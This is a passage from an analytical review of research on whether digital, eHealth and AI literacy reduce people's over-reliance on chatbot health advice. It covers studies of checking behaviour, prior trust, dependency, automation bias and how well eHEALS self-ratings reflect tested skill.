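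This result supports the protective view less than it first appears to. Literacy had only a small, non-significant effect on over-reliance, meaning agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers. The effect on agreement was the same size when the chatbot was right, so there is no sign that literate participants were better at deciding when to agree. Each question had four options, so a participant could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. Literate participants may simply have chosen better among the remaining options. The data don't rule out real protection, though, since the 95% interval for agreeing with a wrong answer runs from roughly a 38% cut in the odds to a 20% rise.

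Prior trust in chatbots predicted checking much better. Participants who trusted chatbots more were far less likely to open a non-AI page (−2.72) and agreed with wrong answers more often (0.71). Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, enthusiastic style.

The number of non-AI pages that participants opened had almost no relation to whether they answered correctly (−0.03, p = 0.663), probably largely because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately picked questions on which online sources mislead, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. The chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, from a later, better-known study, and several websites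 make the same mistake. A participant who searched could therefore find a page that gave the same answer as the chatbot, and stop there. In their written comments, participants most often said that they settled on an answer when several sources agreed.

Opening other AI sources did predict accuracy (0.20), but checking may not be the reason here either. Participants who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate overall, but they did no better on questions for which they opened more than usual. More capable users may simply be more likely to consult a second chatbot. AI explanations can even make people worse at recognising misinformation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which participants who read ChatGPT's analyses of persuasion strategies became less accurate.

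The experiment used trivia questions, for which participants earned £0.10 each, and people may well take more care over their health. Many participants also dropped out when they learned they had to install a browser extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. But trivia is in one way an easy test, because a layperson who finds a good source can usually understand it, which is less certain for a page about drug interactions.

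People seeking health information seem to adjust their checking to what is at stake. Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, reviewed 27 studies and found that people described checking mostly when the stakes were high or the answer seemed doubtful. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 115 of the 199 participants also said they checked only under certain conditions. However, the browser logs suggest that checking was more of a habit, since 82 people opened non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none.

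Even people who check advice when the stakes are high must first recognise that the stakes are high, and nothing in the aspirin advice from Bean's study would have prompted them to search.

### Judging the source

Digital literacy may affect how well people check information more than how often they check it. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories. Participants with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

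A survey of 407 adults in the Tabuk region of Saudi Arabia gives some reason to think that people with higher eHealth literacy choose better health sources. *eHealth Literacy and Trust in Health Information Sources* (Alhewiti, 2025) compared scores on eHEALS, an eHealth literacy scale, with trust in five kinds of source, adjusting for demographic factors. Each extra point of trust in specialised health websites, on a five-point scale, was associated with an eHEALS score about 1.8 points higher, while each extra point of trust in social media was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower. Literacy was not significantly related to trust in relatives, in general websites or in doctors, whom 94% of respondents considered trustworthy.

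The protective view predicts this pattern. More literate respondents trusted the better sources more and the worse ones less, whereas a simple version of the adoption argument would suggest more trust in everything online. The evidence is modest, since respondents rated their own literacy and 15 well-connected local people spread the survey through their networks.

Alhewiti did not ask about chatbots, and the skill may not transfer to them. Search results show a hospital's name beside one link and an influencer's beside another, so a reader who knows which to prefer can choose between them. A chatbot combines its material into one answer in one tone. Alon and Levkovich point out that users then tend to judge the answer by its clarity, coherence and apparent confidence, unless the tool makes its sources easy to inspect. A literate user can still ask for sources and open them, but has to think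 to do so.

### Knowing how the machine works

Even without checking a second source, a person who knows that a chatbot produces text from statistical patterns may be less likely to take a fluent, sympathetic reply as a sign of understanding. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compare this to a magic trick losing its wonder once the audience knows how it works.

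The researchers measured AI literacy with knowledge tests instead of self-ratings. They wrote one test of 25 questions about where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation, based on research and teaching materials. They used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to write another test, with 17 multiple-choice questions about 17 competencies from an earlier AI literacy framework. A person's score was the number of right answers. The researchers defined "receptivity" as an inclination to use AI and measured it in several ways.

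The researchers first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI talent and an Ipsos survey of attitudes to AI products. In countries with twice as much AI talent, agreement with favourable statements about AI was about 6 percentage points lower, or just under 4 points lower after adjusting for human development. This is weak evidence about individuals because the index counts things like AI jobs, programming activity and coursework, which describe a country's specialists more than its general public.

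The six studies of individuals are more informative. The table gives the change in receptivity for each extra right answer on the test.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
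| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumer-panel members | Preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
| The same panel | Preference for AI on tasks that don't seem to need them (1–7) | +0.08 |

In four polls the researchers ran, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

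Some evidence supports the magic explanation. In the study of 1,006 US adults, lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this perception partly accounted for their receptivity. The indirect effect was between 0.01 and 0.03 per right answer, or about 10% to 30% of the total effect. In the study of adoption readiness, lower scorers also felt more awe at AI, but they rated it as less capable than higher scorers did and feared it more.

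These participants were drawn to AI without thinking highly of its abilities, which complicates the link with over-trust. Awe might still lead someone to act on a chatbot's advice, but none of the studies tested this.

Across the 26 tasks, the gap between low and high scorers narrowed when the task seemed objective. The last study used ten pairs of tasks, each pair from a single field. In news, for example, it paired writing an opinion piece with checking facts and sources. Low scorers were keener than high scorers on AI for tasks like the opinion piece, but less keen on it for tasks like fact-checking.

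Medical advice can seem to need human qualities, as when comforting a frightened patient, or it can look more like calculation, as when matching symptoms to a list of diseases. If people see diagnosis as calculation, those with more AI literacy may be more willing to leave it to a chatbot, and demystification would not protect them where a wrong answer can do the most harm. One of the ten pairs concerned health care, but the researchers averaged it with the other nine.

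The evidence is also weaker for chatbots than for other AI tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data on the 401 online workers and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and apps for meditation or sleep. One standard deviation more AI literacy was associated with about a third lower odds of having used one of these other tools, but only 6% lower odds for writing assistants, which was not significant. With the original study's control variables, the relation for writing assistants was stronger, and significant on some measures, so it is unstable rather than clearly absent.

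Careless answering could explain part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on a knowledge test and appears to use website builders and image generators, which most participants had never tried. The distortion would be smaller for writing assistants, since about two-thirds had used one. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link remained in the study of 26 tasks after Tully and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks or admitted to answering at random.

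*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on health from an experiment with 500 American adults. Among the 116 who saw only the usual short warning that AI can make mistakes, people who knew less about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, trusted them more for health information and were more confident about deciding when to rely on them. This result fits demystification better than the adoption argument.

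But the test of AI literacy had only two questions, and one of them asked how to approach information from a language model. Someone who knows that the right answer is to be cautious will probably also report less trust, so the test partly measures the same thing as the outcome. Lower trust may also lead people to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice, so it is not necessarily better calibrated.

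### Why the adoption surveys point the other way

These findings could be consistent with the surveys in which higher literacy was associated with more use, because the studies may measure different outcomes or different kinds of literacy.

| Study | Literacy | Outcome | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Ding | Digital health literacy | Intention to use generative AI for health | Positive |
| Alhur and Alnasser | Self-rated eHealth literacy | Intention to follow unchecked AI advice | Negative |
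| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI terms | Agreement with wrong answers | Not significant |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested AI knowledge | Past use of AI tools | Negative |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tested AI knowledge | Trust in AI for health | Negative |

Zhu and Ding's findings can be reconciled with Alhur and Alnasser's because the two studies measured different outcomes. Both concern the ability to deal with online health information, but one measured whether people intend to use a chatbot and the other measured what they intend to do with its advice. The same person can consult a chatbot often and also check its advice often. Research has concentrated on the intention to use generative AI, which 19 of the 27 studies reviewed by Alon and Levkovich measured. Six measured verification and four measured reliance.

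Tully and colleagues also measured use and still found a negative relation, so different outcomes can't explain their results. The explanation must be the kind of literacy measured, and their data on the 401 online workers allow a partial test of this. Those participants also completed a questionnaire on "technology readiness", or how inclined they were to take up new technology, which is closer to the confidence and ease that drive adoption. Among the same people, those with higher readiness used AI tools more and those who scored higher on the AI knowledge test used them less, even when both measures were in the same model.

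Results may also depend on whether researchers test people's AI literacy or ask them to rate it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more frequent chatbot users rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms (a correlation of 0.41). But in the study of online workers, those who used AI tools more did worse on a test. Regular use probably teaches people the vocabulary, and perhaps makes them more confident, without teaching them much about how the systems work. The relation between AI knowledge and reliance could also be curved, in which case samples with different levels of knowledge could produce different results.

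If ease with technology increases over-trust in AI health advice and knowledge of AI reduces it, the people most at risk are those who are comfortable with technology but know little about AI. There may be many such people, since the correlation between technology readiness and tested AI knowledge was only 0.27 among the 401 online workers. If both follow a bell curve, about four in ten people with above-average readiness have below-average knowledge of AI.

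## The case that habit and prior trust matter more than literacy

If habit and prior trust matter more than literacy, two people with similar habits and prior trust should accept about the same share of wrong answers, even if one has much better digital skills. Literacy would then have no consistent effect of its own on over-reliance.

If people over-trust AI health advice because of *learned dependency*, meaning habitual reliance on AI that grows with repeated use, newcomers should be fairly careful at first and become less so over time. If the cause is prior trust, people who have never used a chatbot may accept its errors from the first question.

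### Health literacy and the intention to use chatbots

In September 2024, Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues surveyed 1,990 people aged 16 to 74 in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia. Their paper, *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, applies UTAUT2, a technology acceptance model that includes habit and enjoyment. They added health literacy to the model, using respondents' self-ratings on ten statements. The table gives the range of each coefficient across the four countries.

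| Predictor of intention | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.44 to 0.53 | In every country |
| Habit | 0.28 to 0.32 | In every country |
| Enjoyment | 0.22 to 0.45 | In every country |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.12 to 0.24 | In every country |
| Health literacy | −0.02 to 0.08 | In none |

The average of the four literacy estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, is about 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.11. So among people who were alike on the other predictors, one extra point of health literacy on its four-point scale went with a change in intention of at most about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

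The survey measured health literacy, not digital skill, so this result doesn't mean digital skill is irrelevant. The closest measure to digital skill was facilitating conditions, which covered devices, a reliable internet connection and knowledge. It did predict intention. The model also adjusts for perceived usefulness, which may hide part of literacy's effect, as in the Saudi ChatGPT survey.

The result for habit is weaker evidence than it looks. A typical item was "I automatically turn to generative AI whenever I have questions about my health." Someone who agrees with this will almost certainly also intend to use generative AI for health. About 60% of respondents had never used it for that, and Matthes and colleagues warn that much of the variation in habit may reflect the difference between users and non-users. They didn't measure trust in AI.

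Even if literacy has no effect on intention, it could still matter later, because people with low health literacy may be less able to spot a chatbot's errors, as Matthes and colleagues point out.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) measured how much 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, trusted each of 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The researchers judged ten replies accurate and five inaccurate. Participants who rated their health literacy one point higher trusted the replies 0.11 points less on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants overall trusted inaccurate replies about two points less than accurate ones.

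However, the analysis estimated a single effect of literacy for accurate and inaccurate replies together. If more literate people trusted the accurate replies more and the inaccurate ones less, the two differences could largely cancel out. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of literacy on overall trust, but not against an effect on how well people distinguish accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

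Literacy also seems to have little influence on how people respond to a tool's qualities. *Understanding continuance intention toward AI-driven healthcare services* reports that, among users with higher eHealth literacy, good information did slightly more to make AI health services seem useful, and ease of use mattered slightly less to their plans to keep using them.

### Dependency and altered discharge instructions

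*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments that tested whether dependency on generative AI weakens people's response to errors. The researchers recruited 338 students, nearly all studying business, for the first experiment and 563 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for the second. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their habitual reliance on generative AI, with six items for the students and 17 for the online workers.

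They then saw a hospital patient's discharge instructions beside a version generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some participants got a faithful version, and others got one with deliberate errors in critical medical details, in three places in the students' texts and six in the workers'. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on statements such as "The GenAI's output is accurate".

Checking was unusually easy because the original was on the same screen. Participants could find the errors by comparing the two texts, without any medical knowledge. Missing the errors is therefore better evidence of low effort than of ignorance.

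In both experiments, participants trusted accurate versions more, but this gap was smaller among people with higher dependency. The interaction between accuracy and dependency was −0.399 for the students and −0.459 for the online workers. Leaving out the terms for highlighting and personal characteristics, the result for the workers is:

trust = constant + 0.203·Correct + 0.822·Dependency − 0.459·(Correct × Dependency)

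This is the earlier acceptance equation, but with trust as the outcome instead of acceptance and dependency in place of literacy. Dependency is measured as the distance from the average score. Each extra point of dependency adds 0.822 points of trust for an inaccurate version, but only 0.363 (0.822 − 0.459) for an accurate one.

The next table works this out, counting from the trust that a worker of average dependency placed in an inaccurate version.

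| Dependency | Trust in inaccurate version | Trust in accurate version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point below average | −0.82 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One point above average | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.26 |

The equation implies that people more than 0.44 points above the average trusted inaccurate versions more than accurate ones. Careless reading alone wouldn't cause that, since someone who skims should trust both about equally. The reversal may be an artefact of fitting straight lines to ratings that level off near the top of the scale.

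Ahmed and colleagues take the coefficient of 0.822 to mean that dependent users trusted AI more overall, but under their coding it applies only to inaccurate versions. This matters more for the students, whose trust in inaccurate versions rose by 0.277 with each point of dependency, while their trust in accurate versions fell by 0.122 (0.277 − 0.399). More dependent students were worse at telling the two apart, but they didn't clearly trust AI more overall.

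The effects of accuracy are also hard to compare between the experiments. The students' coefficient was 2.107, about ten times the workers' 0.203, even though the workers' texts contained twice as many errors. The paper describes both dependency scores as centred on the average, but the students' 95% interval, from 1.34 to 2.88, is much wider than a simple comparison of two halves of the sample should give, which suggests that the model used the raw scores. If so, 2.107 is the gap for a student with a dependency score of zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The gap would be about 0.9 for a student at 3 and 0.1 for a student at 5.

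### What else could explain the result

Ahmed and colleagues assigned the errors at random, but they could only measure dependency on AI. Habitual use may make people less careful. Alternatively, people who trust AI from the start, or who dislike effortful reading, may both come to depend on it and overlook its mistakes. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, and a single questionnaire cannot show that anyone learned their dependency.

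The trust and dependency scales also overlap. Among the students, they correlated so strongly (0.697) that they failed a standard test of whether they measure different things. Longer scales passed the test in the second experiment, but two of the four trust items there were "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy". Both are about AI in general, so an error in one set of discharge instructions might hardly change the answers. These items partly measure prior trust, which would also help explain why accuracy made so little difference to the workers.

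Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. They would score high on both dependency and trust whichever version they saw, which could produce a negative interaction without any effect of habit. Only about 1% of the workers gave the same response to every item on a scale, which rules out the most extreme form of this problem but not milder ones.

Ahmed and colleagues tested bold text as a remedy by highlighting key passages for half of the participants. For the workers, these passages included all six altered places. Highlighting had no significant effect on average trust in either experiment. This is weak evidence that highlighting failed, because useful highlighting would lower trust in inaccurate versions and might raise it in accurate ones, leaving the average much the same. The published regression results don't include the interaction between highlighting and accuracy,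 which would test this directly.

Highlighting did not significantly weaken the effect of dependency. The students' results are too imprecise to be informative. For the workers, the 95% interval includes reductions of at most about 0.1 in the size of the −0.459 interaction, so bold text offered dependent users little help at best.

### Trust before habit

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions from the American law-school admission test and made numerical estimates with advice from a language model. How often people used such tools had almost no correlation with whether they followed the advice on the test questions (0.02) or how far they moved their estimates towards it (0.06), and neither figure was significant. Frequent users did think more highly of the advice, but if repeated use creates over-reliance, they should also have followed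 it more often.

Evidence on health advice is similarly weak. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people with more experience of generative AI rated the sources of advice, including the human nurse, as slightly more competent, so experience wasn't linked to higher ratings for AI in particular. All the advice was accurate, so the experiment didn't test over-reliance. Denecke and Gabarron found that people who had never used a chatbot for medical advice trusted the replies slightly more than those who had, though the difference was not significant.

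Frequent users sometimes rate AI health advice more highly. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* reports this pattern for advice about sitting too long at work, but notes that digital literacy, education or a general liking for technology could explain the higher ratings.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for prior trust. In one of its experiments, participants relied on a language model's advice 83% of the time on the first trial. Trust was high even among people who had never used such a model, so their trust cannot have come from habit. Reliance fell when participants learned after each trial whether the advice had been right.

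The models' influence also depended on how sure participants were of their own answers. In final trials without feedback, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time when participants had started with low confidence, compared with 44% in another experiment when they had started with high confidence. Someone with an unexplained symptom often has no confident answer of their own, and feedback on health advice is slow. Health literacy could still matter by giving people a firm belief to weigh against the chatbot's reply, though this helps only if the belief is right.

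Trust seems to make people more willing to accept advice in general, but no better at choosing which advice to accept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with a language-model assistant in which users who rated their trust above 8 over-relied 56.4% of the time, while users who rated it below 5 under-relied 65.1% of the time. Users gave these ratings during the task, so the ratings partly reflect how the assistant had performed. However, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust in chatbots generally and found that it also predicted agreement with wrong answers.

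Habit may still matter if dependence differs from frequent use. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* describes a three-wave survey of 648 medical students. Students who depended more on generative AI scored lower on a measure of clinical reasoning, even after adjustment for how often they used it. For example, a student who uses a chatbot weekly and copies its diagnosis might depend on it more than one who uses it daily to test an argument.

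The distinction between depending on AI and using it often would explain why dependency predicted misplaced trust in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, while frequency of use predicted little elsewhere. But it also weakens the claim that dependency comes from repeated use. If people can use AI often without becoming dependent, something else must determine who does, and prior trust is an obvious candidate.

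### A curve instead of a straight line

Literacy could also appear to have no steady effect if a little knowledge increases reliance and more knowledge reduces it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this idea with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or entirely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer.

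The researchers built an index of "AI background" that weighted familiarity (such as having read about AI) at 40%, experience (such as coding or using an AI application) at 40%, and a two-question quiz at 20%. The predicted chance of switching after an AI suggestion was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

Horowitz and Kahn explain this through the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Complete novices are slightly averse to AI advice. Beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People with the most background know when to question it.

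The fall in switching at high index scores is less certain than the rise before it. The 16% figure is what the published coefficients give for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions right, so very few people had high measured knowledge. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, and three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so on that curve more background went with more switching for most people. The unadjusted averages peaked earlier, near the middle of the sample.

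Half of the experimental suggestions were meant to be right, so switching was not always over-reliance. A closer measure of discernment is the share of decisive switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the idea that experienced people use advice better, even if they don't always use it less.

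Prior trust mattered here too. Respondents with above-average trust in AI switched more often when the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested than when they described it as still in training. The description made much less difference to respondents with below-average trust. People who distrust AI may therefore ignore good evidence that a tool is reliable.

The general idea could apply to health, where lay people also have to judge an unfamiliar problem with help from a machine that may be wrong. A beginner who has seen a chatbot explain a blood test well might expect it to assess chest pain just as well. The percentages don't apply to patients, however, because the respondents had seconds to decide, received a verdict without an explanation and risked nothing themselves. A patient can take longer, ask further questions and compare the answer with their symptoms. Horowitz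 and Kahn list the military setting among their study's limits.

A curved relationship between health literacy and reliance would still complicate the null results. Matthes and colleagues fitted straight lines, as did Denecke and Gabarron. If reliance rises and then falls as literacy increases, a straight line fitted to the whole range could be almost flat even though literacy matters at every point except the peak.

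### Whether literacy builds the habit

Habit and literacy need not be rivals. If digital skill leads to earlier and heavier use, as the adoption argument holds, a run of helpful answers may teach skilled users to stop checking. Literacy would then increase over-reliance through dependency, even if it also helped people to spot errors. With trust in wrong answers as the outcome, the two effects add up:

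total effect of literacy = direct effect + (effect of literacy on dependency × effect of dependency on trust)

Suppose that more literate people trust wrong answers 0.25 points less than equally dependent people with less literacy, but are also 0.30 points more dependent. These two figures are invented. In the second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the effect of dependency was 0.822, so the total effect of literacy would be −0.25 + 0.30 × 0.822, or almost zero. A researcher who compared more and less literate people directly would conclude that literacy makes no difference, while one who adjusted for dependency would conclude that it protects people.

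Some evidence supports separate parts of the chain from digital habits to trust in AI health advice. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* reports that people who used telehealth (remote medical care) were more likely to use AI for health, which fits the idea that existing digital habits encourage adoption. In *Can users trust AI doctors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 users in China. Those who used AI doctor chatbots more found them more honest and competent, and people who thought so were more willing to follow their advice. But people who trust a chatbot also have more reason to use it, and the survey didn't test how users would respond to a wrong answer.

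In *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026) make almost all of this argument. They suggest that digitally skilled older people consult AI more and so encounter more errors, without necessarily being better at recognising them. Their survey of 860 Chinese users aged 61 to 76 found that people who consulted AI more also relied on it more (a coefficient of 0.451), but their model doesn't include digital literacy.

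Chen and colleagues also had no objective measure of whether people made good decisions. They found that reliance was associated with better health decisions (0.225), but respondents rated those decisions themselves, on statements about feeling healthier and being confident in their choices. One reliance item was about seeing no need to check AI advice against other sources, and someone who never checks may feel confident because they haven't discovered any mistakes.

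The link between literacy and dependence is the least certain. *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* notes that researchers rarely separate heavy use from dependence, and that they need more evidence on whether AI literacy affects how one leads to the other. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* measures both digital literacy and AI dependence, but at the same time, so it cannot show that one led to the other. Its outcome is also anxiety, not dependence.

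No study appears to have tested every step from digital literacy to chatbot use, to dependency, to accepting wrong health advice. A full test would measure people's skills before they started using a chatbot, follow their use for months and then show them answers known to be wrong. An easier first step would be to repeat the second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues and add a test of digital skills. That could show whether digitally literate people are more dependent and whether they trust wrong answers less than equally dependent people who are less literate, though not whether the literacy or the dependency came first.

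## Whether literacy scores measure skill or confidence

Most of the surveys described so far asked respondents to rate their own ability to find or judge health information, often on eHEALS, rather than testing it. This hardly matters if people rate themselves accurately. But if their ratings mostly reflect confidence, a finding that more "literate" people use chatbots more, or check them more, is a finding about people who feel capable.

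### The eight statements

eHEALS dates from 2006. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Three statements are about finding information: knowing what health resources exist online, where the helpful ones are, and how to find them. Two are about using the internet to answer health questions and putting the answers to use. Another two are about having the skills to evaluate health resources and being able to tell good ones from bad. The last is about feeling confident in using online information to make health decisions.

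None of these statements has a right answer. Someone who chooses "agree" for all eight scores 32 out of 40, even if the websites they consider reliable are full of errors. Only the last statement mentions confidence, but the others also record what people believe about their own abilities.

People who agree with one statement on the eHEALS tend to agree with the rest. *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?* (van der Vaart, van Deursen and colleagues, 2011) reports an internal consistency of 0.93 in one Dutch sample and 0.92 in another, where 1 is the maximum. The scale is therefore statistically reliable, but that doesn't show it measures skill, because people can consistently misjudge their own abilities.

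Many researchers who use eHEALS acknowledge that its scores reflect perceived competence rather than objective performance, as *The relationship between health literacy and satisfaction with medical care* (2026) does. The scale is also dated. *Digital Health Literacy in Elective Open-Heart Surgery Patients* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover interpreting data from health apps or judging health claims on social media. It has no statement about chatbots either, so even an accurate self-rating may mostly describe a person's skill at searching the web.

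### Ratings compared with performance

Van der Vaart and colleagues gave questionnaires to a first sample of 189 patients with rheumatic diseases. A second sample of 88 adults from the Twente region filled in eHEALS and then attempted nine health-related assignments on a university computer, in sessions of about an hour and a half. The table shows how often they succeeded at each kind of task and how closely their success matched their eHEALS scores.

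| Skill | Example | Tasks completed | Correlation with eHEALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a browser | Saving a file | 73% | 0.12 |
| Navigating | Using unfamiliar menus and site designs | 73% | 0.19 |
| Finding information | Searching for health information | 50% | 0.05 |
| Using information | Making a decision based on several sources | 35% | 0.11 |
| All tasks | | | 0.18 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant. The lowest was for finding information, although three of the eight statements are about that skill. People who scored above the median on those tasks rated themselves 3.47 per statement on average, and people who scored below it rated themselves 3.43.

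Van der Vaart and colleagues concluded that eHEALS is not a valid measure of eHealth literacy. That is a strong conclusion from 88 people, since the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.38. The data fit poorly with the correlation of at least 0.4 that the researchers had wanted to see, but are compatible with a modest one.

Neter and Brainin (2017), in *Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy*, found a modest relation between eHEALS scores and overall performance among 82 Israelis aged 50 and over. Researchers brought a laptop to each person's home and set 15 health-related tasks, which took about an hour and a half. The success rate was 83% for accessing information, 63% for appraising it and 57% for applying it. The correlation was 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.52. That interval overlaps with the Dutch one, so the two results don't contradict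 each other.

Age may account for part of the Israeli correlation. The weaker performers were on average ten years older than the stronger ones and had used the internet for fewer years. If older people do worse on the tasks and also think of themselves as bad with computers, scores and performance will be correlated across the sample, even if people of the same age have little idea how their skills compare.

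The results for appraisal matter most for AI advice. People's ratings of their own ability to appraise information correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well they appraised it in the test. This gives little reason to believe someone who says they can tell good health information from bad. Their ratings of their ability to find information predicted tested appraisal better (0.49), though with 82 people, chance could explain some of the difference.

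Performance tests also have faults. The Dutch test had only two assignments on using information, and working on an unfamiliar computer could hurt anyone's performance. Random error of this kind lowers correlations. If the tests had a reliability of 0.7 and eHEALS one of 0.92, correcting for error would raise the Dutch correlation from 0.18 to 0.22 and the Israeli one from 0.34 to 0.42. Even then, most of the variation in performance would be unrelated to how people rate themselves.

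### How rarely researchers test

*Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* (Crocker, Feng and Duncan, 2023) found 313 studies that measured eHealth literacy. Only 33 tested performance in any way, while 280 relied entirely on self-ratings, and 210 used eHEALS. The 33 studies used 29 different tests, only two of which appeared in more than one study, so their results are difficult to compare.

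Crocker and colleagues did not pool the correlations between eHEALS and performance. They say the research shows little or no association and cite Neter and Brainin in support, but this understates Neter and Brainin's correlation of 0.34. Crocker and colleagues also cite a 1982 meta-analysis by Mabe and West, which found that self-ratings of many kinds of ability had an average correlation of 0.29 with measured ability. By that standard, eHEALS is about as accurate as self-ratings usually are.

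Crocker and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because people mistake fluency for skill. Someone who can quickly find an answer online may believe they are good at finding accurate ones. Chatbots could make this worse, because they give almost everyone an answer quickly.

Of the tests in their review, the one by Liu and colleagues is closest to what a chatbot user has to do. Liu's team showed 1,588 adults pieces of online health information and asked whether each was right or wrong. Like chatbot users, the participants had to judge the claim itself, without a familiar website's name to guide them. But the test doesn't measure how well people ask questions, which is where the headache patient in Bean's experiment went wrong.

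Most instruments for measuring digital health literacy still rely on self-ratings. *How Many Instruments Do We Need?*, an overview by Kaboth, Harst and colleagues (updated March 2026), found that 20 of 33 instruments used only self-report. One instrument, eHEALS, accounted for 163 of the 234 uses it counted. *Measuring eHealth Literacy in the European Economic Area* (2026) found no performance-based instruments, possibly because it excluded tests that cover only some of the skills in the definition it used.

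A few instruments include both self-ratings and test questions, so the two can be compared in the same people. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of the Digital Health Literacy Instrument (DHLI-BrA)* (2024) reports results for one such instrument, given to Brazilian adolescents. Scores on its test questions correlated with two established tests of health literacy at 0.47 and 0.45. The self-ratings correlated with one of those tests at 0.19.

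### How far health literacy and eHealth literacy overlap

People who are comfortable with online health information are not always those who understand health information best. *Examining the relationship between health literacy and eHealth literacy in adult populations* (Edwards, Dorstyn and Oxlad, 2025) pooled 23 studies with 25,505 participants and found a correlation of 0.29 between health literacy and eHealth literacy (95% interval 0.21 to 0.37). Nineteen of the studies used the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS).

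The correlation between health literacy and eHealth literacy was weaker when researchers tested health literacy than when people rated their own. This could be because two self-ratings partly measure the same confidence, or the same habit of agreeing with statements. But the most common test, the Newest Vital Sign, is also narrow. It consists of questions about a nutrition label, which mainly require reading and arithmetic, while many of the self-rated questionnaires also cover appraising and applying information, as eHEALS does. Studies with narrow measures of health literacy found correlations between −0.11 and 0.27, while those with broader measures found correlations of up to 0.61. The correlation may therefore be weaker for tests because they are tests, because they are narrow, or both.

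A correlation of 0.29 is easier to picture as a share of people. Suppose that both kinds of literacy follow a bell curve and that their joint distribution is also normal. Of the people above the median on one measure, the share who are also above the median on the other is:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.29, about 59% of people above the median on one measure are also above the median on the other (0.5 + arcsin(0.29)/π ≈ 0.594), and the remaining 41% are below it. If the two measures were unrelated, the split would be 50–50. The same formula works for the correlations between eHEALS and performance.

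| Measures compared | Correlation | Above the median on both, as a share of those above it on one |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 50% |
| eHEALS and performance, van der Vaart and colleagues | 0.18 | 56% |
| Health literacy and eHealth literacy, Edwards and colleagues | 0.29 | 59% |
| eHEALS and performance, Neter and Brainin | 0.34 | 61% |

Among 1,000 people, 500 would be above the median in eHealth literacy, and about 203 of those 500 would be below the median in health literacy. If the adoption argument is right, these 203 are especially concerning, because they are comfortable looking for health answers online but less able than most to judge them.

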